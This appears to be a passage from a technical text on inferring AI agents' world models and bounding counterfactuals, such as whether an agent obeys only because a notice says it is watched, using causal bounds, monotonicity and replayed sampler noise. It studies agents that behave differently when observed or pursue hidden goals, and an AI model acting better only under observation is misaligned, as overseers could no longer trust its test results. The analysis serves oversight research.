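In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that an observer can reconstruct a model of the environment from a sufficiently capable agent's policy, the rule that determines the agent's next action from its goal and what has happened so far. Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who wrote the paper about the limits of behaviour, also worked on this result.

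The environment in this result has finitely many states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s' with a fixed probability P_ss'(a). The agent can always get from any state to any other, and it sees which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

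The observer learns the probabilities by giving the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose a robot can press a lift button that works 70% of the time, which the observer doesn't know. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet either by turning left first and then having the button work at most r times in 100 presses, or by turning right first and then having it work more than r times. The robot's first move shows which outcome it is aiming for. If r is small, a competent robot turns right. As the observer raises r, the robot switches to turning left at about r = 70, so the observer can infer that the button works about 70% of the time.

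A robot that falls short of the best possible performance may switch a little early or late, which blurs the estimate P̂. Richens and colleagues prove that the error satisfies

|P̂_ss'(a) − P_ss'(a)| ≤ √( 2 P_ss'(a) (1 − P_ss'(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points if n = 101 and 2.4 points if n = 1,001. Agents that can achieve longer goals therefore reveal more about their environment. An agent that pursues only immediate results reveals nothing about it, even if its choices are perfect, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely that is.

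The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent is competent at every goal in the set. Richens and colleagues therefore tested the method on agents that each failed completely at some goals, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

These probabilities describe the real environment, but predicting what the AI would do in a new situation requires the world model that the AI acts on. The same algorithm can recover that model, with the same limit on the error, as long as the AI is nearly optimal according to it. The model doesn't have to be correct.

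### Why the two results are compatible

The observer in the robot example works out how likely each result of each action is in the environment where the agent already operates. Bellot and colleagues assume that their AI has all of these probabilities right, which is what grounding means. They show that knowing them often isn't enough to predict what the AI would do in a changed environment.

We can treat the medical AI's treatments as actions, and each combination of blood pressure and health as a state. The observer would learn from a perfect recovery how often each treatment leads to each combination. World models A and B agree on all of those frequencies but differ on whether and how blood pressure affects health, which the AI doesn't need to know to choose well in training. Richens and colleagues likewise note that when two variables change together, an agent can plan perfectly for any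 goal without knowing which influences the other.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. An observer can recover that model from the agent's behaviour under those changes. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, explains that if the agent is optimal, the observer recovers the exact causal graph and joint distribution of all the variables that influence the agent's utility.

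Suppose observers tell the medical AI that a share q of its patients take the second drug, without saying which ones. Under world model A, treatment 1 is better whatever q is. Under world model B, the advantage of treatment 1 is 0.2 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × q, which reaches zero when q is one third. If the AI switches to treatment 0 at that point, observers learn that its preference gap for patients on the drug is −0.4, and they can reject world model A.

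But to learn this, observers had to test the AI on a population that included patients on the second drug, which is the situation they wanted to predict. A causal world model is worth recovering only if observers can do so with a few easy tests of this kind and then use it to predict the AI's behaviour under many other changes, including ones nobody can stage.

Competence at many goals thus reveals what an agent's actions do, while competence in many environments also reveals what other interventions would do. Richens and colleagues suggest that abilities may form a hierarchy like Pearl's hierarchy of questions. Neither kind of competence is enough to answer the counterfactual questions in Pearl's third layer. A causal graph and a joint distribution are enough for interventional questions but not for counterfactual ones, because the no-effect and reversal models of the watched agent have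 the same interventional probabilities and give opposite counterfactual answers.

### Do real agents meet the assumptions?

Competence at every goal is the least realistic requirement. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents whose policy is deterministic and depends only on the goal and the current state. It proves that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate short of 100% there is some deep enough goal on which it does worse. Small shortfalls compound over long tasks, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 100 independent sub-goals does only 37% as well as possible on all of them together.

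Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. If the agent does well on these goals, the observer can recover its estimate of the transition more accurately than the general theorem guarantees. With n = 101, δ = 0.1 and a transition that happens half the time, the maximum error falls from 7.5 to 3.7 percentage points. For transitions on which the agent does not do well, any world model built from its behaviour is wrong by a non-trivial amount. The algorithm also takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent's choices against it. It can therefore confirm that an agent understands a part of the world that the tester already understands, which is useful before deployment, but it doesn't uncover unknown beliefs.

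Language model agents also choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the recovery theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two ways of meeting a goal would succeed at least half as often as the best agent in any environment, so its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

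The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states, and the agent can achieve one without noticing. Such an agent makes only its first move with any information, and after that it can do no better than move at random. Cifuentes points out that if the goals instead refer to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. Developers often reward agents for results that a grader can see, which is closer to this second kind of goal.

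Both approaches also rely on knowing the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer knows the agent's utility or a close proxy, while Richens and colleagues assume that the agent pursues the goal it receives. If the robot has some other reason to turn left, it will start to do so at a lower value of r, and the observer will underestimate how often the button works. Safety testers can't simply assume that an AI has no hidden goal, because that is among the main things they worry about. Bellot and colleagues add that some AIs may not maximise expected utility at all. Developers might train one never to take certain kinds of harmful action, however useful, and its choices would then need a different analysis.

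Experiments can partly test whether language models act on consistent beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this in three domains, which were screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases in each domain, they asked a model 16 questions that all depended on the same unknown fact, such as whether a patient had the disease. The model had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision for others, such as whether to accept a bet. They then used some of the answers to infer a single number for the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other answers.

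For the most capable models, these predictions put the answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of their variation. Weaker models were much less predictable. The method also worked well for capable models on question types and subjects that Smolin and Wilder had left out when they fitted it. This is good evidence that a capable model's answers about one fact reflect something like a single belief. It is weaker evidence for a whole world model, because the experiments didn't check whether beliefs about many facts fit together causally or survive a change in the environment.

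The Mythos 5 incident points the other way, because the model could recognise real systems from isolated pieces of output but usually didn't during its task. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs can change a lot as it reasons, so it sometimes makes sense to attribute them to a single run. Observers who piece together a world model from thousands of runs might therefore end up with one that no individual run acted on.

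A strictly optimal AI, which always took the decision its world model ranked highest, would respond to each input in one fixed way, apart from ties. Predicting what it does without the notice would therefore also show what a particular watched run would have done without it, as with deterministic code. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models come closer to strict optimality, switching from one decision to the other around a threshold of belief. But these models' choices remain partly random, and near the threshold the same belief can lead to either decision.

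## How tightly do test results bound a counterfactual, and which assumptions close the gap?

A language model's choices are partly random, so tests seldom produce the rates of exactly 0% or 100% that would settle a counterfactual. Less extreme rates can still rule out many answers. Suppose testers flip a coin to decide which runs get the notice, and the agent obeys in 90% of watched runs and 60% of unwatched runs. We want to know the share of runs in which the agent obeys only because somebody is watching.

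### From two rates to a range

Let b be that share. The tests fix the totals in this table, and subtraction gives the other three entries in terms of b:

| | Carries on when unwatched | Obeys when unwatched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys when watched | b | 0.9 − b | 0.9 |
| Carries on when watched | 0.4 − b | b − 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

No entry can be negative, so b must be between 0.3 and 0.4. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, give the general rule. If p₁ is the rate of obeying with the notice and p₀ the rate without it, then

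max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ b ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

These bounds are sharp, meaning that each end of the range is the true value under some causal model that fits the data, so no analysis of the same data can narrow the range without a further assumption.

An investigator usually starts from a run whose outcome is known. Because a coin decided who got the notice, the four types of run are equally common among watched and unwatched runs. We can therefore divide the entries in the table by the relevant total:

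| What happened | What the investigator asks | Range of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Watched, obeyed | Would it have carried on unwatched? | 33% to 44% |
| Unwatched, carried on | Would it have obeyed if watched? | 75% to 100% |
| Watched, carried on | Would it have obeyed unwatched? | 0% to 100% |
| Unwatched, obeyed | Would it have carried on if watched? | 0% to 17% |

Pearl calls the first of these the probability of necessity and the second the probability of sufficiency. Both ranges are narrow enough to be useful. A watched run that obeyed would probably have obeyed unwatched too, and if an unwatched agent ignored its instruction and caused an accident, a notice would probably have prevented the accident. The same tests leave the third question completely open. It concerns only the watched runs that carry on, and these are 10% of watched runs, so an uncertainty of 10 percentage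 points about all runs allows any answer from 0% to 100% for this group.

The lower limit on the probability of necessity equals 1 − p₀/p₁ whenever the notice helps on average, so it exceeds 50% when the watched rate is more than twice the unwatched rate. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this doubling of the risk as a test of legal responsibility, and that the test is conservative because the true probability can be well above the lower limit. A ratio below two therefore doesn't show that a suspected cause probably made no difference. In our example the ratio is 1.5, but the upper limit of 44% does show that the notice probably made no difference to a run that obeyed.

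Real results can be much less informative. In Anthropic's experiment on admissions of possible harm, the rate rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described their question as a private note. By the same calculation, between 52% and 100% of the admissions made with that description would not have occurred without it.

The width of the range for b is the smallest of p₀, 1 − p₀, p₁ and 1 − p₁, so the range is narrow when either rate is near 0% or 100%. It is widest, from 0% to 50%, when both rates are 50%, as in the no-effect and reversal models.

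### What the operators' choices reveal

Logs can narrow these ranges, but only if the runs that got the notice were not chosen at random. Operators may know things about a run that the testers did not record, and their choices then reflect some of that knowledge.

Suppose that in experiments the system obeys 90% of the time when every prompt includes the notice and 60% of the time when none does. In ordinary use, on the same kinds of run, operators include the notice in half of all runs, and the system obeys in 96% of the runs with it and 94% of the runs without it. The figures from ordinary use alone make the notice look almost useless.

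The subtraction that earlier showed how patients who chose an AI doctor would have done with a human one also shows how the watched runs would have behaved without the notice:

P(Y_0 = 1) = P(X = 0, Y = 1) + P(X = 1, Y_0 = 1)

The experiment gives 0.60 for the left side, and the logs give 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47 for the first term on the right. The last term is therefore 0.60 − 0.47 = 0.13, or 26% of the watched runs. Among the runs that received the notice, it raised obedience from 26% to 96%.

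This difference of 70 points is the effect of treatment on the treated. It is counterfactual, since it concerns what watched runs would have done unwatched, yet logs and experiments together determine it exactly. For the unwatched runs, the same subtraction gives (0.90 − 0.48) / 0.5 = 84% obedience with the notice, compared with 94% without. The operators were using the notice where it raised obedience and omitting it where it would have lowered it.

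The earlier rule then applies within each group. Between 70% and 74% of watched runs obey only because of the notice, and between 0% and 6% of unwatched runs would obey only with it. The overall range for b shrinks from 30–40% to 35–40%. For a watched run that obeyed, the probability that it would have carried on without the notice is between 73% and 77%. An investigator with only the coin-flip tests would have put that probability at 33% to 44%, which is correct for runs selected by a coin but far too low for runs selected by the operators.

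Tian and Pearl combine these steps into one formula for the probability of necessity (PN), with any limit below 0 or above 1 cut off there:

[P(Y = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1) ≤ PN ≤ [P(Y_0 = 0) − P(X = 0, Y = 0)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

The subtraction works because the notice has only two values, present or absent. If some prompts mentioned a human observer, others an automated monitor and the rest nobody, the experiment without a notice would still supply one equation, but it would have two unknowns, one for each group that saw a notice, so only their combined total would be identifiable.

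It also requires that the logs and tests cover the same population, and that the notice have the same effect whether testers or operators add it. Deja (2026), in *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*, uses a design that meets the first condition by randomly assigning units to receive the treatment, go without it, or choose freely. A developer could do the same with the notice by leaving the choice to operators in a random third of runs. The second condition would fail if, for example, operators who chose to add the notice also watched more closely and stepped in.

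Narrower bounds can change a decision. In an example that Deja takes from Mueller, Li and Pearl, a health authority is short of vaccine and wants to give it to people who would survive only if vaccinated. Experiments put the share of such people at 20% to 57% among older patients and 10% to 55% among younger ones, so they don't settle which group to vaccinate first. Observational data can narrow the ranges to 20% to 40% for older patients and 40% to 55% for younger ones, so the younger patients should go first.

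### Splitting the runs into groups

Testers can also narrow the bounds by recording more about each run. Suppose a fifth of tasks give the agent access to customers' money. On those tasks it obeys half the time when watched and never when unwatched. On the others it always obeys when watched and obeys 75% of the time when unwatched. The overall rates are still 90% and 60%. Because each type of task now has one rate at 0% or 100%, the share of runs that obey only when watched is exactly 50% for tasks with money and 25% for the others. Across all runs, the share is exactly 30%.

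Other splits leave the range unchanged. If half the tasks were short, with rates of 99% and 95%, and half were long, with rates of 81% and 25%, the averages would again be 90% and 60%. The limits would be 4–5% for short tasks and 56–75% for long ones, which average to the original 30–40%. Splitting narrows the range only when different terms in the formula set the limit in different groups.

Testers must use features that the notice cannot affect, such as the type of task. They therefore cannot use mentions of the observer in the agent's reasoning, because the notice may have prompted them.

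Detailed features also split the data into very small groups. Deja cites a simulation with 15 yes-or-no features, which make 32,768 combinations. Even with five million experimental and five million observational samples, only 529 combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in both. Deja's method sorts units into a few groups chosen to preserve information about the bounds. With 1,500 units, it achieved 80% to 85% of the narrowing that the full set of features would allow. Each limit is the largest or smallest of several noisy estimates, which tends to make the estimated range too narrow. In the simulations, ordinary confidence intervals covered the true end of the range as little as 78.5% of the time. Choosing the relevant term on one half of the data and estimating it on the other raised the minimum coverage to 93% but widened the intervals.

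For a language model, recording also has limits. Mueller and colleagues point out that even very detailed features cannot show who benefits from a treatment. If testers recorded everything in the prompt, or reran the agent from a saved state, the sampler would still make some outcomes random, so the rates would stay away from 0% and 100% however finely the testers divided the runs.

### Bounds on harm

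The same table gives bounds on counterfactual harm when each outcome is simply a success or a failure. An action harms someone if it fails for them and the default would have succeeded. If the action succeeds at rate s and the default at rate s₀, then

max(0, s₀ − s) ≤ harm ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s)

The upper limit can be reassuring. Under any causal model, an action that fails in only 1% of cases cannot harm more than 1% of people.

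Bellot and colleagues give a different formula in their Theorem 6, which concerns how much harm an AI believes its decisions cause. Their lower limit is max(0, s + s₀ − 1) and their upper limit is min(s, s₀). This lower limit cannot be right, because it equals 1 when both the action and the default always succeed, and in that case nobody comes to harm. Their proof correctly reduces harm to the probability that the default would succeed and the action fail, but then uses the action's success rate where its failure rate belongs. The published conference version contains the same error.

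The correction matters for the two treatments that Richens and colleagues compared. Half of patients recover untreated, and 80% recover with either treatment. The true harm is 0% for one treatment and 10% for the other. Both values fall within the corrected limits of 0% and 20%, but outside the printed limits of 30% and 50%. The error is easy to overlook because both formulas give the same result in Bellot and colleagues' medical example. There, treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, and both formulas put the harm of choosing treatment 1 between 0% and 40%. Their broader conclusion, that an AI's behaviour narrows the range of its possible beliefs about harm, still holds after the correction.

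### Monotonicity

The data alone give bounds, and further assumptions can reduce them to a single value. The best known is monotonicity, which here means that the notice never makes a run less obedient. In the first table, the share of runs that obey only when unwatched, b − 0.3, is then zero, so the share that obey only when watched is 30%. A watched run that obeyed would have carried on unwatched with probability one third, and an unwatched run that carried on would have obeyed with probability 75% if watched. No watched run that carried on would have obeyed unwatched, a question the data alone left completely open.

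Even with monotonicity, an investigator who uses only logs can get the wrong answer. Suppose the operators put the notice on half of all runs, and 92% of the watched runs and 72% of the unwatched runs obey. Epidemiologists often calculate the fraction attributable to the cause as (0.92 − 0.72) / 0.92, or 22%. Tian and Pearl show that this equals the probability of necessity only if nothing confounds the comparison and monotonicity holds. If experiments give 90% obedience with the notice and 60% without it, the operators were not choosing at random, and the correct figure under monotonicity is (0.82 − 0.60) / 0.46, or about 48%.

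An agent could violate monotonicity if it took the notice as a sign that it was in a test where nothing is real, and so saw no reason to stop. It could also do so if it expected the observer to step in if stopping mattered. Other violations could happen by accident. Changing a prompt slightly alters the probabilities of many later words, so the same random draws can produce a different text, and some borderline runs are likely to flip the wrong way. Strict monotonicity across every run is therefore hard to believe for a language model.

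It may still be nearly true. The first table shows that b equals 30% plus the share of runs that obey only when unwatched. If an investigator has reason to think that this share is at most 2%, then b is between 30% and 32%.

Data can refute monotonicity. If adding the notice never reduces obedience, then putting it in every prompt must do at least as well as the operators' mixture of watched and unwatched runs, and putting it in none must do no better:

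P(Y_0 = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y_1 = 1)

The results from the operators who chose so well break this rule. Their runs obeyed 95% of the time overall, compared with 90% when every run had the notice, so the notice must have made some runs less obedient. Tian and Pearl note that such a result could also arise if the logs and the experiment came from different populations. Finding any type of task on which the notice lowers the rate of obedience would also refute monotonicity. Passing these checks does not confirm it, because in every group the testers examine, the runs that the notice makes more obedient can offset a small number that it makes less obedient.

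### Invertible mechanisms

When an outcome is a number rather than a yes or no, researchers often assume that the mechanism is invertible, or bijective. Abduction then recovers the noise exactly, and the model predicts a single outcome for every counterfactual.

But invertibility alone is not enough, as the two coin models showed. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) gives a similar pair of models for numerical outcomes, which we can apply to the agent. Suppose a grader scores how carefully the agent reports its work, and the noise U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

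- In the first model, the score is U with the notice and U − 1 without it.
- In the second model, the score is U with the notice and −U without it.

Under both models, watched scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and unwatched scores from −1 to 0, so no experiment that varies the notice can distinguish the models. If an unwatched run scored −0.2, the first model implies that U was 0.8 and that the run would have scored 0.8 if watched, while the second model implies 0.2 for both.

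The two models differ on whether a run would keep its rank if the agent were watched. A score of −0.2 is better than 80% of unwatched scores. Under the first model, a run with that score would also have beaten 80% of watched runs if watched, but under the second it would have beaten only 20%. The two equations given at the start for the watched agent differed in a similar way. Under one, the most reluctant agents were the last to stop whether or not they were watched, and under the other they were the first to stop when unwatched.

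Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023) show in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* that further assumptions can make every counterfactual about an outcome identifiable. In the simplest case, the noise must be a single number that is independent of the cause, and raising it must always move the outcome in the same direction, whatever the value of the cause. We then take the run's rank among runs with the actual cause and read off the outcome at the same rank among runs with the other cause. Researchers call this same-direction condition monotonicity too, but "order preservation" is a less confusing name because the condition concerns the effect of the noise rather than the effect of the notice.

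The condition is reasonable for some engineered systems. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues apply it to video streaming, to estimate how fast a past download would have been at a different video quality. The noise is the network's capacity at that moment, and more capacity means a faster download at any quality. In simulations, the squared error of their estimates was 4% to 10% of that of a standard simulator, which assumes that the choice of quality doesn't affect speed.

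A long run of a language model involves thousands of random draws, so its text depends on many hidden numbers rather than one. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that when the noise has several dimensions, the data generally don't determine the counterfactuals. In their example, the noise is two independent numbers from a normal distribution, which form a round cloud when plotted. Rotating the cloud doesn't change its shape, so a rival model can rotate the noise for watched runs only and still fit all the data, while pairing each watched run with a different unwatched run than the original model does. A further theorem by Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah allows several dimensions, but it requires a recorded variable that accounts for all dependence between the cause and the noise and shifts the noise in enough different ways.

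Order preservation also makes little sense for choices with no natural order, such as the choice of the next word. Researchers need another rule for these choices, such as the Gumbel-max assumption, which specifies which option the same random draws would produce if the probabilities changed.

When theory doesn't settle whether a counterfactual is identifiable, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman suggest training one model on the data, then training a second to fit equally well while giving counterfactual answers as different as possible from the first model's. In an example that satisfied order preservation, the second model's fit got worse as soon as it began to disagree. In an example with two-dimensional noise, it kept a good fit until its answers differed from the first model's about as much as the counterfactual outcomes differed from the actual ones. This method can reveal that an answer is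 unreliable, but failing to find a model that fits equally well and disagrees doesn't prove that none exists.

### Dropping order preservation

Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, study mechanisms in which a hidden factor can move the outcome in different directions depending on the context. In robotics, for instance, the same small hidden push can move an object one way or the other depending on how the gripper touches it. Tan, Chen and Du still assume that the mechanism is invertible within each context, but they allow the direction to change between contexts.

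Tan and colleagues' replacement condition compares the true model with rivals that fit the data. We match each noise value in the true model to the value in the rival that gives the same outcome, and the condition requires this matching to be the same in every context. If it is, the rival is the true model with its noise relabelled, and the two agree on every counterfactual. Tan and colleagues also show how two invertible models can disagree without this condition. If the noise is symmetric around zero, a mechanism that flips the noise's sign when X is negative fits the same data as one that never does. After observing an outcome of y at X = 1, the first predicts −y at X = −1 and the second predicts y.

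This result clarifies the role of order preservation but gives investigators little they can check. The theorem shows that the new condition is equivalent to the rivals being relabelled copies of the true model, so assuming the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. Anyone can build a rival that breaks the condition by reversing the noise in some contexts but not others, as in the pair U − 1 and −U. Investigators need something other than the data to rule such rivals out.

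Tan and colleagues built a learning system around these ideas and tested it on simulated mechanisms. When the direction flipped at a threshold, the system's mean squared error on counterfactuals was 0.16, compared with about 0.73 for three other methods. Its built-in preference for certain kinds of flip evidently suited those mechanisms, but nobody knows whether a similar preference would suit a language model.

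### What a causal graph adds

A causal graph shows which variables influence which, and which of them share noise, but it doesn't specify the functions that relate them. Engineers often know part of the graph for an AI agent because they built the software around the model. Shpitser and Pearl devised algorithms that take a graph and a counterfactual question, and either return a formula for the answer in terms of experimental results or fail. The algorithms are complete, which means that when they fail, no such formula exists without further assumptions.

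The method draws a copy of the graph for each set of conditions in the question and connects the copies through their shared noise. It merges variables that must have the same value across copies, then sorts the rest into groups linked by noise. If every group involves only one value of each cause, an experiment can measure each group separately, and the answer is the product of the results. The method fails if any group involves two different values of the same cause.

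Suppose the notice affects whether the agent first asks its operator for confirmation (M), and that both the notice and the asking affect whether it obeys. With the notice the agent asks in 80% of runs, and without it in 30%. We want to know how often watched agents would obey if they asked only as often as they would have done unwatched. If M and Y share no noise, the answer is

P(Y_{1, M_0} = 1) = Σ_m P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1, M = m)) · P(M = m | do(X = 0))

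If watched agents obey in 95% of runs when they ask for confirmation and 70% when they don't, this gives 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 77.5%. The notice raises obedience from 60% to 90% overall, so 17.5 of the 30 points would remain without the extra requests for confirmation. The graph lets us calculate this even though it involves two incompatible conditions.

We cannot determine from the same graph whether a particular watched run would have obeyed if unwatched. Y_1 and Y_0 depend on the same noise, so they belong to one group in which the notice is both present and absent. The no-effect and reversal models show the problem, because both have the same graph, with one arrow from the notice to the agent's response.

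Even the question about confirmation depends on a doubtful assumption. An agent has usually written some reasoning before it decides whether to ask, and that reasoning can affect both whether it asks and whether it obeys. If the notice also changes the reasoning, the formula no longer holds. Investigators who know only part of the causal graph may still be able to narrow the range, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) studies bounds for that case.

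The table compares the assumptions, using the 90% and 60% example where it applies.

| Assumption | What it identifies | Can data test it? | How plausible is it for an AI agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin decides which runs get the notice | A range of 30% to 40% for runs that obey only when watched | Testers can guarantee it | Very plausible in tests, rarely true of logs |
| Logs and tests cover the same population, and the notice works the same way in both | The exact effect on runs that got the notice, and often narrower ranges | Partly: some combinations of results would refute it | Good if the weights, software and mix of tasks are the same |
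| Monotonicity | Exactly 30% | Data can refute it but not confirm it | Doubtful for every single run, but perhaps nearly true |
| Invertibility alone | No definite answer about an individual run | Not from the outcomes of tests | Poor for yes-or-no outcomes with complex noise |
| Order preservation, with one-dimensional noise independent of the cause | Every counterfactual about the outcome | Randomising secures the independence, but tests on the cause cannot check the order | Good for quantities such as network speed, poor for generated text |
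| Invertibility, with the same translation of noise in every context | Every counterfactual in the model | No | Unknown |
| A causal graph that states which variables share noise | Some questions about separate steps, but not whether one run would have obeyed unwatched | Partly: experiments can contradict a graph | Good for fixed code, doubtful for steps inside the model's reasoning |

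## If the weights and the sampler are known, is the counterfactual known?

Besides its test results, a language model's developers have its weights (the numbers that training produced) and its sampler (the code that turns its output into text). These might seem enough to compute what a run would have written under a different prompt.

At temperature zero, the developers can find out what the watched agent would have written without the notice by deleting the notice and running the model again. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, the weights give every token in the vocabulary a probability, and a sampler picks one. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters into the pick. At zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token, so the prompt determines the output, except that rounding differences between runs can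 occasionally change the pick when two tokens are almost equally probable.

Most systems run at temperatures above zero. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models perform worse when their tokens are selected deterministically. Rerunning one of these systems at temperature zero would show only what a differently configured system does.

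### Which token would the same draw have picked?

Suppose at one step the model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the sampler picks B. Without the notice in the prompt, the probabilities would have been 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Would the sampler have picked C?

The weights give the token probabilities in both the actual and the counterfactual case, but which token the same random draw would have picked in the counterfactual case also depends on how the sampler turns a draw into a token. Inverse-CDF sampling, a common method, divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random number.

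If the order is A, B, C, then B originally covered 0.5 to 0.8, so the random number was in that range. After the change, B covers 0.3 to 0.6 and C covers 0.6 to 1. A third of the numbers that could have produced B would produce it again, and the other two thirds would produce C. If the order is B, A, C, then B covers 0 to 0.3 both before and after the change, so the sampler would certainly have picked B again.

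The table also includes Gumbel-max sampling, which gives each token its own random number, and a fresh draw, which does not depend on what happened the first time.

| Method | Would have picked A | Would have picked B | Would have picked C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-CDF, order A, B, C | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Inverse-CDF, order B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gumbel-max | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Fresh draw | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

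All four methods produce the same token probabilities under each prompt, so no number of test runs could show which one the system uses. The weights alone are consistent with any probability of C from 0% to 100%. This is the same problem as with the no-effect and reversal models, and it remains even though the developers can read every weight.

### The Gumbel-max trick

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, met this problem in medicine when they wanted to know how individual patients, who moved at random between several states of health, would have fared under a treatment policy that an AI had learned. In one of their examples, four states have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and the patient ends up in state 2. A different treatment would have made the probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Inverse-CDF sampling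 implies that this patient would certainly have ended up in state 3 if the states are taken in numerical order, but in state 4 if the last two are swapped.

The first answer is odd, because the other treatment makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag therefore proposed a condition called counterfactual stability, which rules such answers out. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i as things were, and p'_i its probability after the change. If we observed outcome i, then the outcome could have been j instead only if

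p'_j / p_j > p'_i / p_i

The result can switch from one token to another only if the second token's probability was multiplied by a larger factor. In the three-token example, B's probability stays the same, A's falls to 0.6 times its old value, and C's doubles. A draw that produced B could therefore have produced C under the new probabilities, but not A.

Stability narrows the range of possible answers but still allows more than one. Draws that produced C must produce C again, because no other token's probability grew as much. These make up 0.2 of all draws, so the other 0.2 of C's new probability must come from draws that produced A or B. If it all comes from B, two thirds of B's draws switch to C, and if it all comes from A, none do. Both of the inverse-CDF orders in the table happen to satisfy stability here. The fresh draw violates it, since it can produce A when the original draw produced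 C.

To get a single answer, Oberst and Sontag chose a specific mechanism. The Gumbel-max trick was already a well-known way to sample, and they gave it a causal reading:

1. For each token, draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Turn it into Gumbel noise, g = −log(−log u).
3. Add g to the logarithm of the token's probability.
4. Pick the token with the highest total.

For the counterfactual, we keep every token's g and change only the probabilities. The figure of 1/6 is easiest to derive if we picture the same procedure as a set of alarms. Each token's alarm goes off after a random time, with a rate equal to the token's probability, and the token whose alarm goes off first is chosen. B's alarm went off first, at time T. The changed prompt doubles C's rate, which halves its time, and leaves B's time the same. C would therefore have been chosen if its alarm had originally been due before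 2T, that is, less than T after B's. C's alarm had a rate of 0.2, and T has a rate of 1, the sum of all three tokens' rates, so the chance that C's alarm was due in that interval is 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or 1/6.

With only two tokens, Gumbel-max and inverse-CDF sampling always give the same counterfactual probabilities. Oberst and Sontag prove that for two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity. If an agent's decision to stop were a single choice between "stop" and "continue", either sampler would therefore guarantee monotonicity, which investigators otherwise have to assume.

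But stability applies to one token at a time, and an agent usually writes many tokens before it decides. Once one token changes, the model is continuing a different text, so all later probabilities can change too. If each of 500 tokens had an independent 1% chance of switching, fewer than 1% of texts would be unchanged. So even with a stable sampler, the notice could make some runs less obedient.

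### Replaying the noise

Chatzi and colleagues built a sampler that makes these counterfactuals computable. Their causal model has two functions at each step. The first, fixed by the weights, turns the text so far into probabilities, and the second turns those probabilities and some noise into a token. They use Gumbel-max sampling for the second function, then change the text and reuse the original noise.

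Saving the noise itself would mean storing one number for every token in the vocabulary at every step. Chatzi and colleagues instead save the state of the random number generator at each step, which is 16 integers in one widely used software library, and regenerate the noise when they need it. Restarting the generator from the original seed would match the noise to the wrong words. If we changed the fifth word of an answer and let the model continue, the sixth word would get the noise that originally went to the first.

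They tried the method on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a magical island and ends up with nothing. When the researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue with new noise, the text diverged after a few words. When they reused the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but the story later changed and Maeve was reunited with a lost love. Under this sampler, the story would have ended happily if the captain had been named Maeve.

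Chatzi and colleagues ran a larger test on answers to 2,000 questions from real users. They replaced one token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half, then regenerated the rest of the answer. Across these 4,000 cases, the text stayed closer to the original when they replayed the noise than when they drew new noise. With inverse-CDF sampling on Llama, replaying the noise still kept the text closer, but by a smaller margin. The choice of sampler therefore affects counterfactuals in real models as well as in three-token examples.

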